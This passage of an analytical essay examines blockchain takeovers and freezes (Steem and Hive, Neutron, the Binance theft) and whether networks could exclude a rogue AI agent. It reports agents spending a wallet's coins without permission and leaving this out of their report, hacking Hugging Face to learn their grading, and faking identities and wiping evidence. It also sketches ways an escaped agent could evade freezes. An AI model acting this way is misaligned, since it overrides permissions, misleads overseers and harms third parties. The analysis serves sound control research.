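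Some users opposed the freeze on principle, asking why anybody would invest in coins that twenty people could freeze, and accused the witnesses of protecting their own seats and pay. One witness agreed with the aim but would not run the software. Another critic complained that the "temporary" freeze had no end date. In *Softfork 0.22.2 // The Steema Carta*, a witness who ran the software set conditions for lifting the freeze, starting with a written statement of Sun's intentions.

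Sun's first reply was friendly. In *Open Letter To Steem Community*, he invited the top 50 witnesses to a meeting planned for 6 March.

### Forty-four minutes

The top 20 witnesses lost their seats four days before that meeting. Using the ledger, Li and colleagues reconstructed the takeover of 2 March, which lasted 44 minutes:

1. For 27 minutes, three accounts staked coins worth $7.47 million. They and six other accounts gave their votes to a single proxy.
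2. Over the next 8 minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had almost no previous support. All 20 went to the top, and the previous leaders each fell exactly 20 places.
3. In the last 9 minutes, the new witnesses adopted version 0.22.5, which lifted the freeze. The company's own coins then voted for them too.

The newly staked coins came from cryptocurrency exchanges. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported that three exchanges had staked over 42 million STEEM. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) names them as Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, none of which had voted for a witness before. The exchanges were holding these coins for their customers, and angry Steemit users complained that the customers had not known about the staking.

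Those 42 million coins were only about 11% of the supply, but they were enough because other voters had scattered their votes or used few of them. Li and colleagues found that more than half of Steem's voters consistently chose fewer than three candidates, although they could choose 30.

The freeze had covered only the company's own accounts. A supporter of the freeze later wrote that the organisers had discussed including the exchanges but could not believe the exchanges would take sides. By the next day, Binance and Huobi had withdrawn their votes and denied taking bribes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). The takeover still stood, because the company's 65 million coins could now vote. Several Steemit employees resigned, including the lead blockchain developer.

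### Whose property

Sun's team argued in *An Open Letter to the Community* that the witnesses had taken away the company's control of its own assets, an act that "may be deemed illegal and criminal", and that they could do the same to any other user on any terms they liked. In a 3 March tweet quoted by ForkLog, Sun denied ever intending to take over the network and said he had wanted to protect "the sanctity of private property".

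This was a serious argument, because Sun had bought the company openly, had stolen nothing and had not yet used the stake to vote. Li and colleagues note that TRON had never made the company's promise. A commenter on the witnesses' side answered that a company keeps its obligations when its owner changes, so Sun had taken on the promise along with the coins. Courts normally decide whether public statements bind a buyer, but neither side waited for a ruling.

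Sun's conduct after the takeover is harder to defend. His team promised to hand governance back to the community after four to six weeks, once order had returned. But Li and colleagues found that the company's main account kept influencing witness elections until the fifth month after the takeover. Sun had also used votes from coins that belonged to the exchanges' customers to defend private property.

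### An organised counter-vote

On the day of the takeover, a prominent user posted on Steemit, asking people to make that user their proxy or to vote for the 21 community candidates then ranked 22nd to 42nd, and to use all 30 of their votes. The three smaller groups in the example would have to do the same.

Within a day, users responded with nearly 40,000 transactions to change their votes or proxies, about a hundred times the usual number. Ten days later, every candidate on the list had more votes than before the takeover, while most other candidates had fewer.

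Sun's 20 candidates drew most of their support from one proxy, so their totals were nearly equal. A community candidate who could overtake one of them could overtake most. The community could win back some seats with its most popular candidates, but it needed 17 approvals to restore the freeze.

Li and colleagues tracked the struggle by crediting each block to the voters who had elected its producer. Before the takeover, it took at least 49 voters to account for more than half of the blocks. That number fell to 2 in early March. The two sides met on 11 March and failed to agree. By 20 March the number had recovered to about 14, as other holders regained some influence, but they had not been able to freeze the stake again.

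### A new chain without the stake

The former witnesses and their supporters then left. They said in *Announcing the Launch of Hive Blockchain* that a copy of Steem with every user's posts, login details and balance would start at 14:00 UTC on 20 March.

Hive copied Steem's balances except those of Steemit Inc. and of accounts that had "actively contributed to (and publicly declared support for) the centralization" of Steem. The owners of the excluded balances could still use their accounts on Hive. The announcement did not include the list of excluded accounts, and commenters repeatedly asked who was on it.

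Steem's new witnesses later counted 326 accounts, holding 83.2 million coins, on the list of those excluded from Hive's airdrop. If that figure includes Steemit's 65 million, as it presumably does, about 18 million belonged to other people. Hive's founders had excluded the stake that started the dispute and also penalised people for supporting the other side.

Hive's founders called the new coins an "airdrop", a free distribution they could give to whomever they chose. Steem's witnesses replied that Hive's own ledger showed transfers out of the 326 accounts, so the coins had existed and somebody had taken them. The account owners still kept all their STEEM on the old chain.

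The new chain succeeded where the freeze had failed because it did not depend on witnesses whom Sun could vote out. Anyone could copy the ledger without his approval, and the excluded coins had no votes on the copy. Hive also made newly staked coins wait 30 days before they could vote for witnesses, so an exchange could no longer swing an election within the hour.

Hive quickly had people to run it and a market for its coin. More than 30 developers were working on it at launch. Li and colleagues found that 25 of Hive's 27 leading block producers kept producing blocks after the takeover, most at the same rate as before. Binance and Huobi, which had helped Sun on 2 March, announced they would support the fork, according to ForkLog.

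Just before Hive launched, Buterin wrote that if it overtook Steem, that would strongly suggest that "the community is in charge and cannot be bought". Sun replied that he was watching to see whether Ethereum Classic, the chain left over from Ethereum's 2016 split, would overtake Ethereum.

The researchers measured concentration by the number of voters behind half of the blocks. On the day of the split, that number rose to 29 on Hive and fell to 5 on Steem. Hive was much less concentrated than Steem, but the community had not regained the level of decentralization that Steem had in February.

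### The chain that Sun kept

Sun's side still had the Steemit website, the Steem name and all of its STEEM. Within two months, the earlier witnesses had stopped producing blocks on Steem. Within five months, 20 newcomers held the elected seats, and only one of them had produced a block before the takeover.

Steem ran almost as well without the people who had built it up. Over the following year, it produced about 360 fewer blocks a day than Hive, a gap of just over 1% of the 28,800 expected. Its coin also kept its value, at least at first. In May, the new witnesses valued the company's 65 million STEEM at about $13 million, or 20 cents each, compared with roughly 18 cents each for the exchanges' coins on the day of the takeover.

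Hive's supporters still owned coins on Steem, which their opponents could now freeze. In early April, the new witnesses froze eight accounts holding 17.6 million STEEM, as *Steem Witnesses Freeze $3.2M in Latest Tit-for-Tat With Hard Fork Insurgents* (2020) reported. In their *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* on the freeze, they accused the former witnesses of abandoning a chain they had promised to protect.

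On 20 May, the new witnesses went beyond freezing funds and used a hard fork, version 0.23, to seize coins from 64 accounts. They had announced the fork only two days earlier. A law firm representing the owners put the total at 23.6 million STEEM, worth about $6.3 million, and asked exchanges not to support the fork, according to CoinDesk (2020).

The witnesses' *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* on the seizure accused opponents of sending malicious transactions, posting spam, draining the fund that paid authors and helping to take other people's coins on Hive. The witnesses also claimed to have behaved better than their predecessors, because they had given notice of the April freeze and had responded to actual events, whereas they said the February freeze rested on speculation about what Sun might do. One user objected that the fork imposed the same punishment on people accused of very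 different things.

Many of the owners could not have moved all their coins in time. Anyone who began unstaking on the day Hive launched would have received only eight of the 13 instalments by 20 May. The fork sent the seized coins to the account community321, but CoinDesk reported that somebody then diverted them.

Within three months, two rival groups had used the same committee's powers against each other, both claiming to protect the network. The first group had shown that 17 witnesses could shut down an account they considered dangerous, but it couldn't ensure that the next 17 would agree on which accounts were dangerous.

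### How much control a stake can buy

Steem was unusually easy to capture because 11% of all coins was enough to win every elected seat. Bitcoin's coins carry no votes, and on Ethereum or networks that use Cosmos' consensus software, someone with 11% of the stake has about 11% of the voting power, which is too little even to block a decision.

A takeover would have been much more expensive if each voter could have chosen fewer candidates. Suppose the limit is four and united defenders have 60 coins. Rule changes need approval from 17 of the 20 elected seats, so the defenders can stop an attacker by holding four. They give 60 votes to each of four candidates. To win 17 seats, the attacker needs at least 60 votes for each of 17 candidates, or 1,020 votes. Each coin supplies four votes, so the attacker needs 255 coins, more than four times what the defenders have. Under Steem's actual rule,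 an attacker needs only about as many coins as the defenders.

Cutting the limit from four votes to one would not make a takeover any harder. The defenders would have 15 votes for each of their four candidates, so the attacker would still need 17 × 15 = 255 coins. Jeong (2020), in *Centralized Decentralization*, reached the same general conclusion, that fewer votes per account make a takeover costlier only up to a point.

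Other networks have had similar weaknesses. Li and colleagues calculate that in October 2019 a single voter had enough stake to take over TRON. They think their analysis also applies to networks such as BNB Chain, Polkadot and Tezos, where coin holders elect or nominate validators, though the details of the voting differ.

A community can also win such a contest. In December 2021, Block.one, the company that launched EOSIO, planned to transfer its early coins to another firm. EOSIO's block producers cut off the company's control of the coins, and no takeover followed. Li and colleagues attribute the outcome to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. The disputed coins were also about 6% of the supply, roughly a third of the share Sun acquired on Steem.

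Any actor who can buy coins, including an AI agent, could try what Sun did, and somebody did buy votes on Neutron in 2026. But the exchanges supplied Sun's decisive votes within half an hour, and they might have refused someone they considered dangerous. Without the exchanges' help, an attacker would have to buy the stake, and large, sudden purchases tend to raise the price and attract attention. A patient buyer could avoid both problems by spreading the purchases over months and many accounts.

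Hive's founders could leave out the company's stake because everyone knew which five accounts held it. This remedy would have worked less well against a patient agent that had divided its coins among hundreds of ordinary-looking accounts. The founders of a new chain would have copied many of those accounts along with everyone else's, and the agent would have had votes on both chains.

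## Whether a rogue AI agent would set off the same response

Nobody has reported a blockchain community acting against an account because an AI controlled it. Operators have so far acted against thieves, hackers who said they meant well and, on Steem, an investor whose voting power they considered too great. Whether they would do the same to an AI agent depends on why they acted in those cases and how many of those reasons would also apply to the agent.

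### Five conditions

The interventions that worked had five things in common. Operators knew which address to act against, people who held coins on the network were losing money, and the money could still be frozen or recovered. A fairly small group could make the decision to intervene, and hardly anyone disputed the facts, even if they disputed the remedy.

| Case | Known address | Network's own holders harmed | Assets within reach | Few deciders | Facts agreed | Result |
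|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly few | Yes | Seizure |
| Parity, 2017 | Yes | Yes, but few | Yes | No | Yes | No action |
| Steem, 2020 | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes | No | Freeze, lifted after eight days |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | Yes | Mostly outsiders | Yes | No | Partly | Partial filtering |
| Bybit, 2025 | Yes | Yes, but few | No | No | Yes | No action |
| Sui, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Seizure |

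Parity is the most instructive case, because the only conditions against a rescue were the large number of deciders and their small stake in the outcome, and no rescue took place. Steem is the only case in the table where operators acted on a fear of future harm, and the freeze didn't last. Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since some conditions tend to occur together. On a network with few validators, for example, a single theft usually hurts a large share of the users.

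A response is faster when fewer parties have to agree to it. In August 2026, while attackers were exploiting the flaw in shared Cosmos software, the team behind a network called XRPL EVM asked its validators to stop before anyone attacked the network. According to XRPL EVM's *Preventive Response to Cosmos EVM incident*, six of the 17 validators did so within about half an hour. They held just over a third of the voting power, which was enough to halt the chain. The team had taken much longer, nearly five hours, to notice the warning.

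Validators' willingness to halt a chain helps little if the thief has already moved the money. MANTRA, one of the networks that attackers robbed that month, halted its chain with about 38 million stolen tokens still in the thief's wallet. The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026) reported that the other 94.7% had already reached a single deposit address at an exchange. After that, the exchange could do more about the theft than MANTRA's validators could.

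When all five conditions hold, operators will accept considerable harm to bystanders. Cronos's validators discarded almost 11,000 blocks to undo the Tectonic theft, which also erased close to two hours of everyone else's transactions, according to The Defiant's *Cronos Restarts Chain by Rolling State Back to Before the Tectonic Exploit*.

### The "AI Agent Takeover" on Neutron

On 22 September 2026, somebody took over two applications on Neutron, a small network connected to the Cosmos Hub, by winning a vote on a proposal called "AIATO: AI Agent Takeover". This is the nearest thing to a precedent involving an AI agent, though it may not have involved one.

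Neutron had been in maintenance mode since June, and its coin, NTRN, was very cheap. Its voters nevertheless had great power. A successful vote could replace the administrators of any application's smart contracts, even if the application had its own committee of key holders to guard them. Antipov (2026), in *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак*, describes how the attacker used this:

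1. The attacker submitted proposal number 9, which looked like an experiment in AI and blockchain governance. It contained 11 commands that could change who administered the contracts of two applications, Astroport and Drop.
2. About an hour before voting closed, a program with a function called "withdraw_all" appeared on the network.
3. About 11 minutes before the count, the attacker bought 31.62 million NTRN for $20,199 and immediately staked them in order to vote.
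4. Once the proposal had passed, the attacker switched ten contracts to the new program and began emptying them.

The active phase took about 24 minutes. GoPlus Security, whose estimates Antipov cites, valued all the staked NTRN at about $113,000 and the assets its stakers could control at about $9.4 million. If the firm used roughly the price the attacker paid, the attacker bought the equivalent of less than a fifth of the staked NTRN. The attacker would then have needed most other holders not to vote, which is likely enough on a network in maintenance.

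The attacker broke none of Neutron's rules, just as The DAO's attacker had broken none of Ethereum's. The law firm Travers Smith made a similar point about two large thefts in April 2026, which exploited weaknesses in how people governed applications rather than faults in the code.

Operators paused Neutron shortly after the attack, but some of the money had already crossed to the Cosmos Hub. The Hub's validators then stopped their own network, although it had no fault and nobody had attacked it. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) put the outage at 24 hours and 48 minutes, and blocks resumed at 12:00 UTC on 23 September. At the restart, validators moved the ATOM in the attacker's address to a wallet several of them jointly control, so they could return it to its owners.

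Accounts differ on how much ATOM the validators moved. Antipov gives 1,227,121, which matches Whale Alert's 1.23 million and the 1.2 million, worth over $2.2 million, that Toon reported. White gives about 1.73 million, citing a later update on the Hub's forum. Part of the difference may be money that came back afterwards. Toon mentions a further transfer of over $300,000 that was stuck on another network, THORChain, and due to return to the Hub. At about $1.80 a coin, that would be about 167,000 ATOM, or a third of the gap, leaving about 336,000 unexplained. The lower figure is the better one for what validators seized at the restart, because three accounts agree on it.

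The proposal's title was apparently only a label. Toon, White and Antipov describe the attack, but none reports that an AI wrote the proposal, bought the votes or moved the money. None names the attacker either, so an AI could have done it, as with most anonymous thefts. The fashionable title may have made a hostile proposal look like a harmless experiment.

The Cosmos Hub's validators halted the chain and seized the stolen coins without needing to know who held the key. It was enough to see that the coins had left Neutron's contracts after a suspicious vote, and where they were now. The validators were also acting for depositors on another network, which was more generous than rescuing only their own users, as some other networks did. But the stolen money included over a million of the Hub's own coins, so many of the victims were presumably ATOM holders.

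### An agent that steals

A small network would probably treat an AI agent that steals funds like any other thief. All five conditions can be met without anyone mentioning AI, and on the Cosmos Hub they more or less were. If the stolen money is still there when operators notice the theft, they will likely freeze it or halt the chain.

A theft by an AI agent would probably not lead to a fork on Bitcoin or Ethereum. Ethereum's community refused a rollback after the Bybit theft, even though the thieves were very unsympathetic. An agent would have to take a much larger share of the coins, or exploit a fault in the network's own rules, to prompt a fork. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers would freeze what they could, as they do after other thefts.

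Knowing that the thief was an AI might make operators more or less likely to intervene. Victims often prefer to bargain with a thief. White records that whoever withdrew $320 million from Liquid in September 2026 returned 3,400 bitcoins and kept about 600, probably as a reward. Bargaining works partly because human thieves fear prison and want money they can spend safely. Operators might doubt that an AI has either motive, and so might resort to a freeze sooner.

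On the other hand, an agent's developer may be rich. A human thief usually cannot repay what he has spent, but victims who traced a theft to an AI company's model could sue the company. If they expected to recover their money that way, they would have less reason to ask validators for help.

### What agents have done so far

The clearest example of an AI taking control of somebody's account is the OpenAI research model that used an Ethereum test wallet without permission in June 2026. According to Grigera Naón, the model was asked to update a crypto trading app and run it on the test network, where transactions also need fees. It had no funded wallet and failed to get free test coins. It then wrote a script that checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were already public.

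One of those accounts had enough coins. According to its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that spending them was acceptable because the phrase was public and the coins were nearly worthless. It finished the job and left the payment out of its report. OpenAI found out 91 days later, on 25 September, when it audited old runs.

No validator would have intervened over a few test coins, but the case shows that an address can be a poor guide to who is using it. The account existed before the model found it, and on the ledger the model's payments had the same valid signatures as the account holder's. Blacklisting the address would have punished the account holder, while the model could have tried the next phrase on its list.

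The Hugging Face incident was far more serious, though it did not involve a blockchain. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents got internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. Grigera Naón reports that the agents used exposed login details and security flaws to reach private data and run code on Hugging Face's servers.

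In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) uses the incident to distinguish types of activity that people often conflate. The agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and broke into somebody else's computers. Sourbut treats full escape, where an AI keeps running beyond its developer's control, as a different kind of event. Full escape was still hypothetical in October 2026.

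For a blockchain's operators, where the model runs matters more than whether it is called "rogue". As long as it runs on its developer's machines, the developer can switch it off, so anybody worried about its coins should call the developer first. Validators would become important only after a full escape, when the remaining ways to hinder the agent would be through its money, its rented computers and the people who dealt with it. The incidents so far are therefore little guide to how a network would respond to an escaped agent.

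### Who could say that an address belongs to an agent

An agent that has stolen nothing leaves no trail of stolen coins to its address, so somebody has to make the connection.

The developer is best placed to link an address to the agent. Its logs may show the model creating an account or signing a payment, as OpenAI's did. If the logs also contain the secret key, the developer can prove the link by signing a message with that key, but it could then also move the coins itself, without the validators' help. The logs will not include any accounts the agent opens after it has fully escaped. Police who seized one of the agent's rented servers might find keys there, and a company that had sold it computing power would know which address had paid.

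Validators would have to take these people's word for it, and AI companies have a poor record of noticing and disclosing such incidents promptly. According to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had used an AI agent to breach its systems, and it emerged only on 21 July that no human was involved. Hugging Face had attributed the attack to a person using an AI tool even though it could examine its own servers.

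Agents have also passed themselves off as people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and made edits under a name almost identical to an administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known months before the public did. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles and wiped evidence of what they had done. So a name or profile attached to a blockchain address is weak evidence about who controls it.

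Statistical detection would flag mostly innocent accounts if a rogue agent controlled only a tiny share of the network. Suppose that a network has a million active accounts and the agent controls ten of them. A program that studies payment patterns flags 99% of the agent's accounts and only 0.1% of everyone else's. That amounts to about 10 of the agent's accounts and about 1,000 belonging to other people, so less than 1% of the flagged accounts would be the agent's. To raise that share to half, the program would have to flag only about one in 100,000 innocent accounts.

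Many of those thousand people would be running trading bots or AI agents that do what their owners want, and such accounts look more like a rogue agent's than an ordinary person's would. A trader could also knowingly make a false accusation against a rival's bot. Validators who froze an innocent firm's money on a false tip would do serious harm, and some might face legal action.

Even after a correct identification, people could still dispute the word "rogue". A critic quoted by Fortune said the Anthropic agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", and Moody considers the term misleading when applied to software. If a person gave the instructions, perhaps that person should lose the money, or the company that deployed the agent should pay for the damage.

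A court could settle some of this. It can hear the developer's evidence in private and test it, which can't be done in a Discord channel. It also doesn't need a human defendant, because American prosecutors can sue property directly. In 2020 they brought a case against 280 cryptocurrency accounts that they linked to North Korean hackers. But winning such a case gives a government the right to the coins without the key needed to move them, so the government still needs an exchange, a token issuer or a majority of validators to carry out the judgment.

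Sanctions work faster, since the US Treasury can list an address without a trial, but they may not apply to an agent that nobody owns. The main American sanctions law covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In November 2024, an appeals court ruled that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property under that law because nobody could own or control them. Coins are easier to treat as property than contracts, but the Treasury might struggle to identify a foreign interest in coins held by an agent that had escaped from an American company.

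### An agent that only pays its bills

An agent that sells programming work and spends the proceeds on rented servers would meet hardly any of the five conditions. Nobody on the network has lost anything. The agent's customers chose to pay it, the server companies gain business, and validators earn fees from every payment, so operators would have little reason to intervene. Reach is the only condition that clearly favours intervention. The coins may sit in the same account for months, which would give operators plenty of time to act.

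Bitcoin's miners and Ethereum's validators would almost certainly not fork to stop a rogue AI agent. They have never taken coins from someone only for being dangerous, and Buterin's objection to forks that rest on facts outside the ledger applies fully. If a government put the agent's address on a sanctions list, some of Ethereum's block builders would leave its payments out of their blocks, as they did with Tornado Cash. The agent would wait at most a few minutes for a willing builder, unless nearly all of them refused.

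A small network's response is harder to predict. An agent that was buying up votes might frighten validators, as Sun's stake frightened Steem's witnesses. An agent that was only earning money would not frighten them unless they believed it endangered people outside the network, and perhaps themselves.

If validators had only a warning to act on, their response would depend largely on who asked for the freeze. Validators on many small networks are registered companies with customers and licences to protect. If the agent's developer and a government both asked them to freeze a particular address, most of these companies would probably agree, and on a network of 100 equal validators, 34 are enough to impose a freeze. This is a guess, because the best-documented freezes all began with a theft or, on Steem, a struggle for control, so there is no record of how validators respond to a warning alone.

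Some people would take the agent's side. Its customers might depend on its work, and those who think code is law would defend its account on principle. Others might believe that a sufficiently advanced AI has interests of its own and should not lose its means of survival without a hearing. The agent could also argue its case on the network's forum.

Even a few such sympathisers could be enough for a hard fork against an agent to end as Ethereum's did in 2016, with a smaller chain on which the target kept its coins. Those coins would probably be worth less, but a community that advertised its refusal to exclude anyone might attract other users who feared exclusion.

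### A program that nobody owns

An agent could also leave behind a smart contract that has no owner, like the pyramid scheme in Marino and Juels's example. The contract's address is public and it cannot move to another one, which removes two of the usual difficulties. But freezing the agent's own account would not stop the contract, because other people's payments keep it running.

Operators can stop such a program by refusing transactions that touch it or by removing its code with a hard fork. Ethereum's developers planned to freeze the Dark DAO the first way in 2016, but found that attackers could use the ban to clog the network. A hard fork would avoid that problem because miners or validators would have nothing to screen. It would also be as simple to write as the fork Parity's supporters wanted, which would have put working code back at one address. But anyone who had the removed code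 could post it again at a new address, and the community would then have to decide whether to fork a second time.

Whether anyone tried to stop the program would depend on whom it hurt. Berachain's validators froze contracts to protect their own depositors, and a small network would probably do the same if an agent's program were robbing its users. The response to a pyramid scheme is less clear, because its victims pay in willingly and early participants profit. A program that hurt only outsiders, such as one that paid for crimes elsewhere, would resemble the malware that Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain have left in place. On Ethereum, I expect that at most some builders would filter the program's transactions, and only after an official order.

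The Internet Computer, a network that hosts entire applications, is better equipped. Its programs, called canisters, pay for computing with prepaid credits called cycles. A canister normally has a controller who can change or stop it, but a developer can remove the controller, leaving nobody in charge. After watching the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on the BBC, one user imagined an AI running in such canisters. It would earn its own cycles by offering seemingly valuable services, then later turn against the people who had paid for them.

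Another user answered that token holders could vote to defend the network against a malicious AI, and advised people to keep their tokens. This defense is technically possible, because the network's governance system can remove the code of any canister, including one without a controller. This would be much worse than a freeze for an AI running in a canister, because it would lose its program as well as its income.

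The advice to keep one's tokens also makes sense, since a rich agent could try to buy votes, as the attacker on Neutron did. But the imagined AI is popular until it attacks. Before the attack, token holders would have to vote to delete a service that many of them used and that had harmed no one, and afterwards the vote might come too late. A copy running on ordinary servers would survive the vote whenever it was held.

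### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most direct evidence would be a request to freeze an address that had stolen nothing, on the grounds that a rogue AI held it. Researchers would need to know who made the request, what proof they offered, how much stake the complying validators held and how long the response took. One network's answer would not be enough, but the same request to twenty networks, with every refusal recorded, would show whether the number of decision-makers matters as much as the responses to thefts suggest.

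Communities could provide some evidence before an emergency. They could hold a binding vote on whether to add dangerous AI agents to criteria like those Gnosis has discussed, and on whose claims about such agents to accept. The vote would reveal more than a survey because validators would be bound by the result. Developers could also rehearse on a test network by naming an address, asking operators to freeze it and measuring how many did.

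Thefts could answer the narrower question of whether operators respond differently to an AI thief than to a human one. If investigators established that an AI had carried out some thefts alone, researchers could compare the responses with those to human thefts of similar size on similar networks. The comparison would work only where operators knew about the AI when they decided how to respond.

Researchers could test attribution separately by assembling accounts they already know are controlled by people, ordinary bots or supervised AI agents. Several investigators would then sort the accounts without help from the developers. The most important result would be how often they accuse an innocent account. If that rate stays near one in a thousand, validators would have good reason to ignore an accusation based only on payment patterns.

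## What exclusion from a network would achieve

If validators identify the right account and agree to exclude it, how much this hurts a rogue AI agent depends on what the agent uses the blockchain for. It might keep savings there, pay for computing, run a smart contract or publish data.

The agent itself normally runs outside the blockchain. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files on a computer. Changing the ledger doesn't delete those files or switch off a server the agent has already paid for.

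### Four uses, four interventions

| Use | Freeze | Seizure | Halt | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding money | Locks coins at listed addresses | Takes those coins for good | Locks everyone's coins until the restart | Removes coins received since the restart point, but returns coins spent since then |
| Paying for computing | Stops new payments from listed addresses | Takes the money for future payments | Stops all payments on that network for a time | Cancels recent payments, but not the computing they bought |
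| Running a smart contract | Works only if it covers the contract's own address | Empties the contract but can leave its code running | Suspends the contract until the restart | Deletes the contract only if it is newer than the restart point |
| Publishing data | Stops new posts from listed addresses | Leaves the data in place | Stops new posts, but old ones stay readable | Removes recent posts from the ledger, but not from other people's copies |

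A rollback could even help the agent. Suppose it pays a server company 50 coins at noon for a month of computing, and that evening validators roll the chain back to its state that morning. Unless the payment goes through again on the restarted chain, the agent has both its coins and the server until the company notices. The Cronos rollback returned $5 million in collateral to the thief in much the same way.

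A halt stops the agent from running only if it lasts longer than the computing time the agent has already bought. The Cosmos Hub's halt in September 2026 lasted about a day, while many server rentals run for a month. An agent that runs on a network's own machines, as some can on Oasis or the Internet Computer, is much more exposed, because the operators could stop the program itself.

### Companies that can freeze a dollar

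An agent that pays its bills in stablecoins also depends on the companies that issue them. Much of the new payment software for agents uses these coins. Crypto Valley Journal describes x402, a standard that the exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare launched in May 2025 to let websites charge agents a small stablecoin payment for each request.

Weeks and Kharif (2026) report in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* that Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation. Each company can blacklist an address through its coin's smart contract without asking validators to change any rules. Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that blacklisting doesn't affect bitcoin and ether in the same wallet.

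The largest test of this power came on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes from 20:05 UTC. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives the times of the main responses, as counted by the analytics firm TRM Labs:

| Time (UTC) | Who acted | Amount stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 21:01 | Tether | $971 million |
| 21:04 | Circle | $823 million |
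| 22:01 | Ripple, which issues a smaller dollar coin | $40.5 million |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial, another issuer | $27.8 million |
| 00:08 | Arbitrum's Security Council | About $30 million |

With later freezes, these companies and the council had stopped about 42% of the stolen money by 00:30, compared with about 3% after the Bybit theft in 2025. Novaknown attributes the difference to the type of coin, since the Bybit thieves took almost only ether, which has no issuer. The Binance thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin.

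Speed also depends on how long it takes to identify the right addresses. On 11 January 2026, Tether froze $182 million at five addresses on the TRON network in a single day. According to The Block's *Tether freezes $182 million in USDT tied to five Tron addresses* (2026), Tether said it acted on a formal request from a law enforcement agency that had been working on the case for several months. Issuers would need similar help to identify the addresses of an AI agent that had stolen nothing.

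Tether's terms of service also let it freeze coins voluntarily if this "appears reasonable and necessary to us". According to a December 2025 count cited by The Block, Tether had frozen about 30 times as much as Circle since 2023. Circle says it freezes coins only when the law compels it to, and that this protects holders from "arbitrary or politically motivated interference". Circle's best-known early freeze, of addresses linked to Tornado Cash, covered only about $75,000, according to Elem and Talmon.

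### Late freezes and mistaken ones

Circle's policy drew heavy criticism after the Drift theft of April 2026. The thieves moved about 232 million USDC from Solana to Ethereum over six hours through Circle's own bridge. ForkLog reported that the investigator ZachXBT had listed 15 cases since 2022 in which Circle acted late or not at all. DL News reported that after the Bybit theft, Circle took more than 24 hours to block one of the hackers' addresses, while Tether acted within hours.

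Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that freezing users' money at the company's own discretion would create a "moral quandary" (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*). But waiting for a legal order does not prevent mistakes. Nine days before the Drift theft, Circle froze 16 wallets in connection with a sealed US civil case and later unfroze five of them (BlockEden.xyz, 2026). AMBCrypto reported that the wallets showed clear business activity and that the freeze request contained errors.

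Tether's mistakes are harder to count. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide, says Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses in twelve months and that only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have ever been removed from the list. The low removal rate could mean that Tether is nearly always right or that appeals rarely succeed.

Academics disagree about whether issuers should use their own judgment in deciding when to freeze funds. Blockworks' *Frozone of DeFi* quotes Omid Malekan, a professor who thinks a company executive should not make such decisions for everyone. Another professor, Austin Campbell, replies that American law protects companies that freeze funds but not companies that ignore known criminal activity. Campbell's argument would support freezing the funds of an agent that steals, but it would be much weaker against an agent that only earns money and pays its bills,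 because that agent may not be committing any crime.

Stopping an agent from spending its coins is simpler than compensating a victim, because it only requires freezing them. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reported that Circle froze a Wisconsin scam victim's stolen coins immediately when a court ordered it to. Circle then said it had no technical means of cancelling them and issuing new ones to the authorities. Tether says it has reissued $1.1 billion in this way.

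### Exchanges, bridges and hosts

An exchange holds its customers' keys, so it can lock an account without anyone else's agreement. It can also refuse deposits from a suspicious address. Coinbase blocked transactions involving the affected wallets during the Binance theft. Investigators already rely on such companies. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), published five days after the theft, the FBI appealed to private firms for help. However, an exchange cannot control coins that never reach it.

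A bridge can keep coins from leaving a network, as the board of Gnosis Chain's bridge did after the Balancer theft. The agent keeps its money but can spend it in fewer places, which gives others time to arrange a freeze. This power is of little use if nobody is ready to use it, as the Drift theft shows.

Hosting companies, which rent out servers, are the only ones of these businesses that can switch off the agent's computers. They need to know which customer's machine the agent is running on, but not its blockchain address. If the IC3 researchers are right that an agent is hard to stop because of where it runs, hosts matter more than validators. It is difficult to judge how quickly hosts act, because a shutdown leaves no public record comparable to a freeze on a ledger. A host also can't shut down copies of the agent on other companies' machines.

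These companies would probably act long before a community had organised a fork. Tether's first freeze in the Binance case came within an hour of the start of the theft, whereas Ethereum's fork over The DAO took 33 days. A fork would probably be unnecessary if an agent kept its money in stablecoins or at an exchange. But no company could freeze bitcoin or ether that the agent held under its own keys. Validators or miners would have to act, and Bitcoin and Ethereum are the two networks least likely to agree to a fork.

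### The cost to everyone else

Any measure that suspends a whole service hurts people who have nothing to do with the agent. After the October theft, Binance temporarily stopped all deposits and withdrawals, according to its *Security Incident Update*. Novaknown reports that traders who had borrowed money could not add collateral, so they lost their positions when prices moved against them. A chain halt can do similar harm, because prices keep changing elsewhere while borrowers on the halted network cannot respond.

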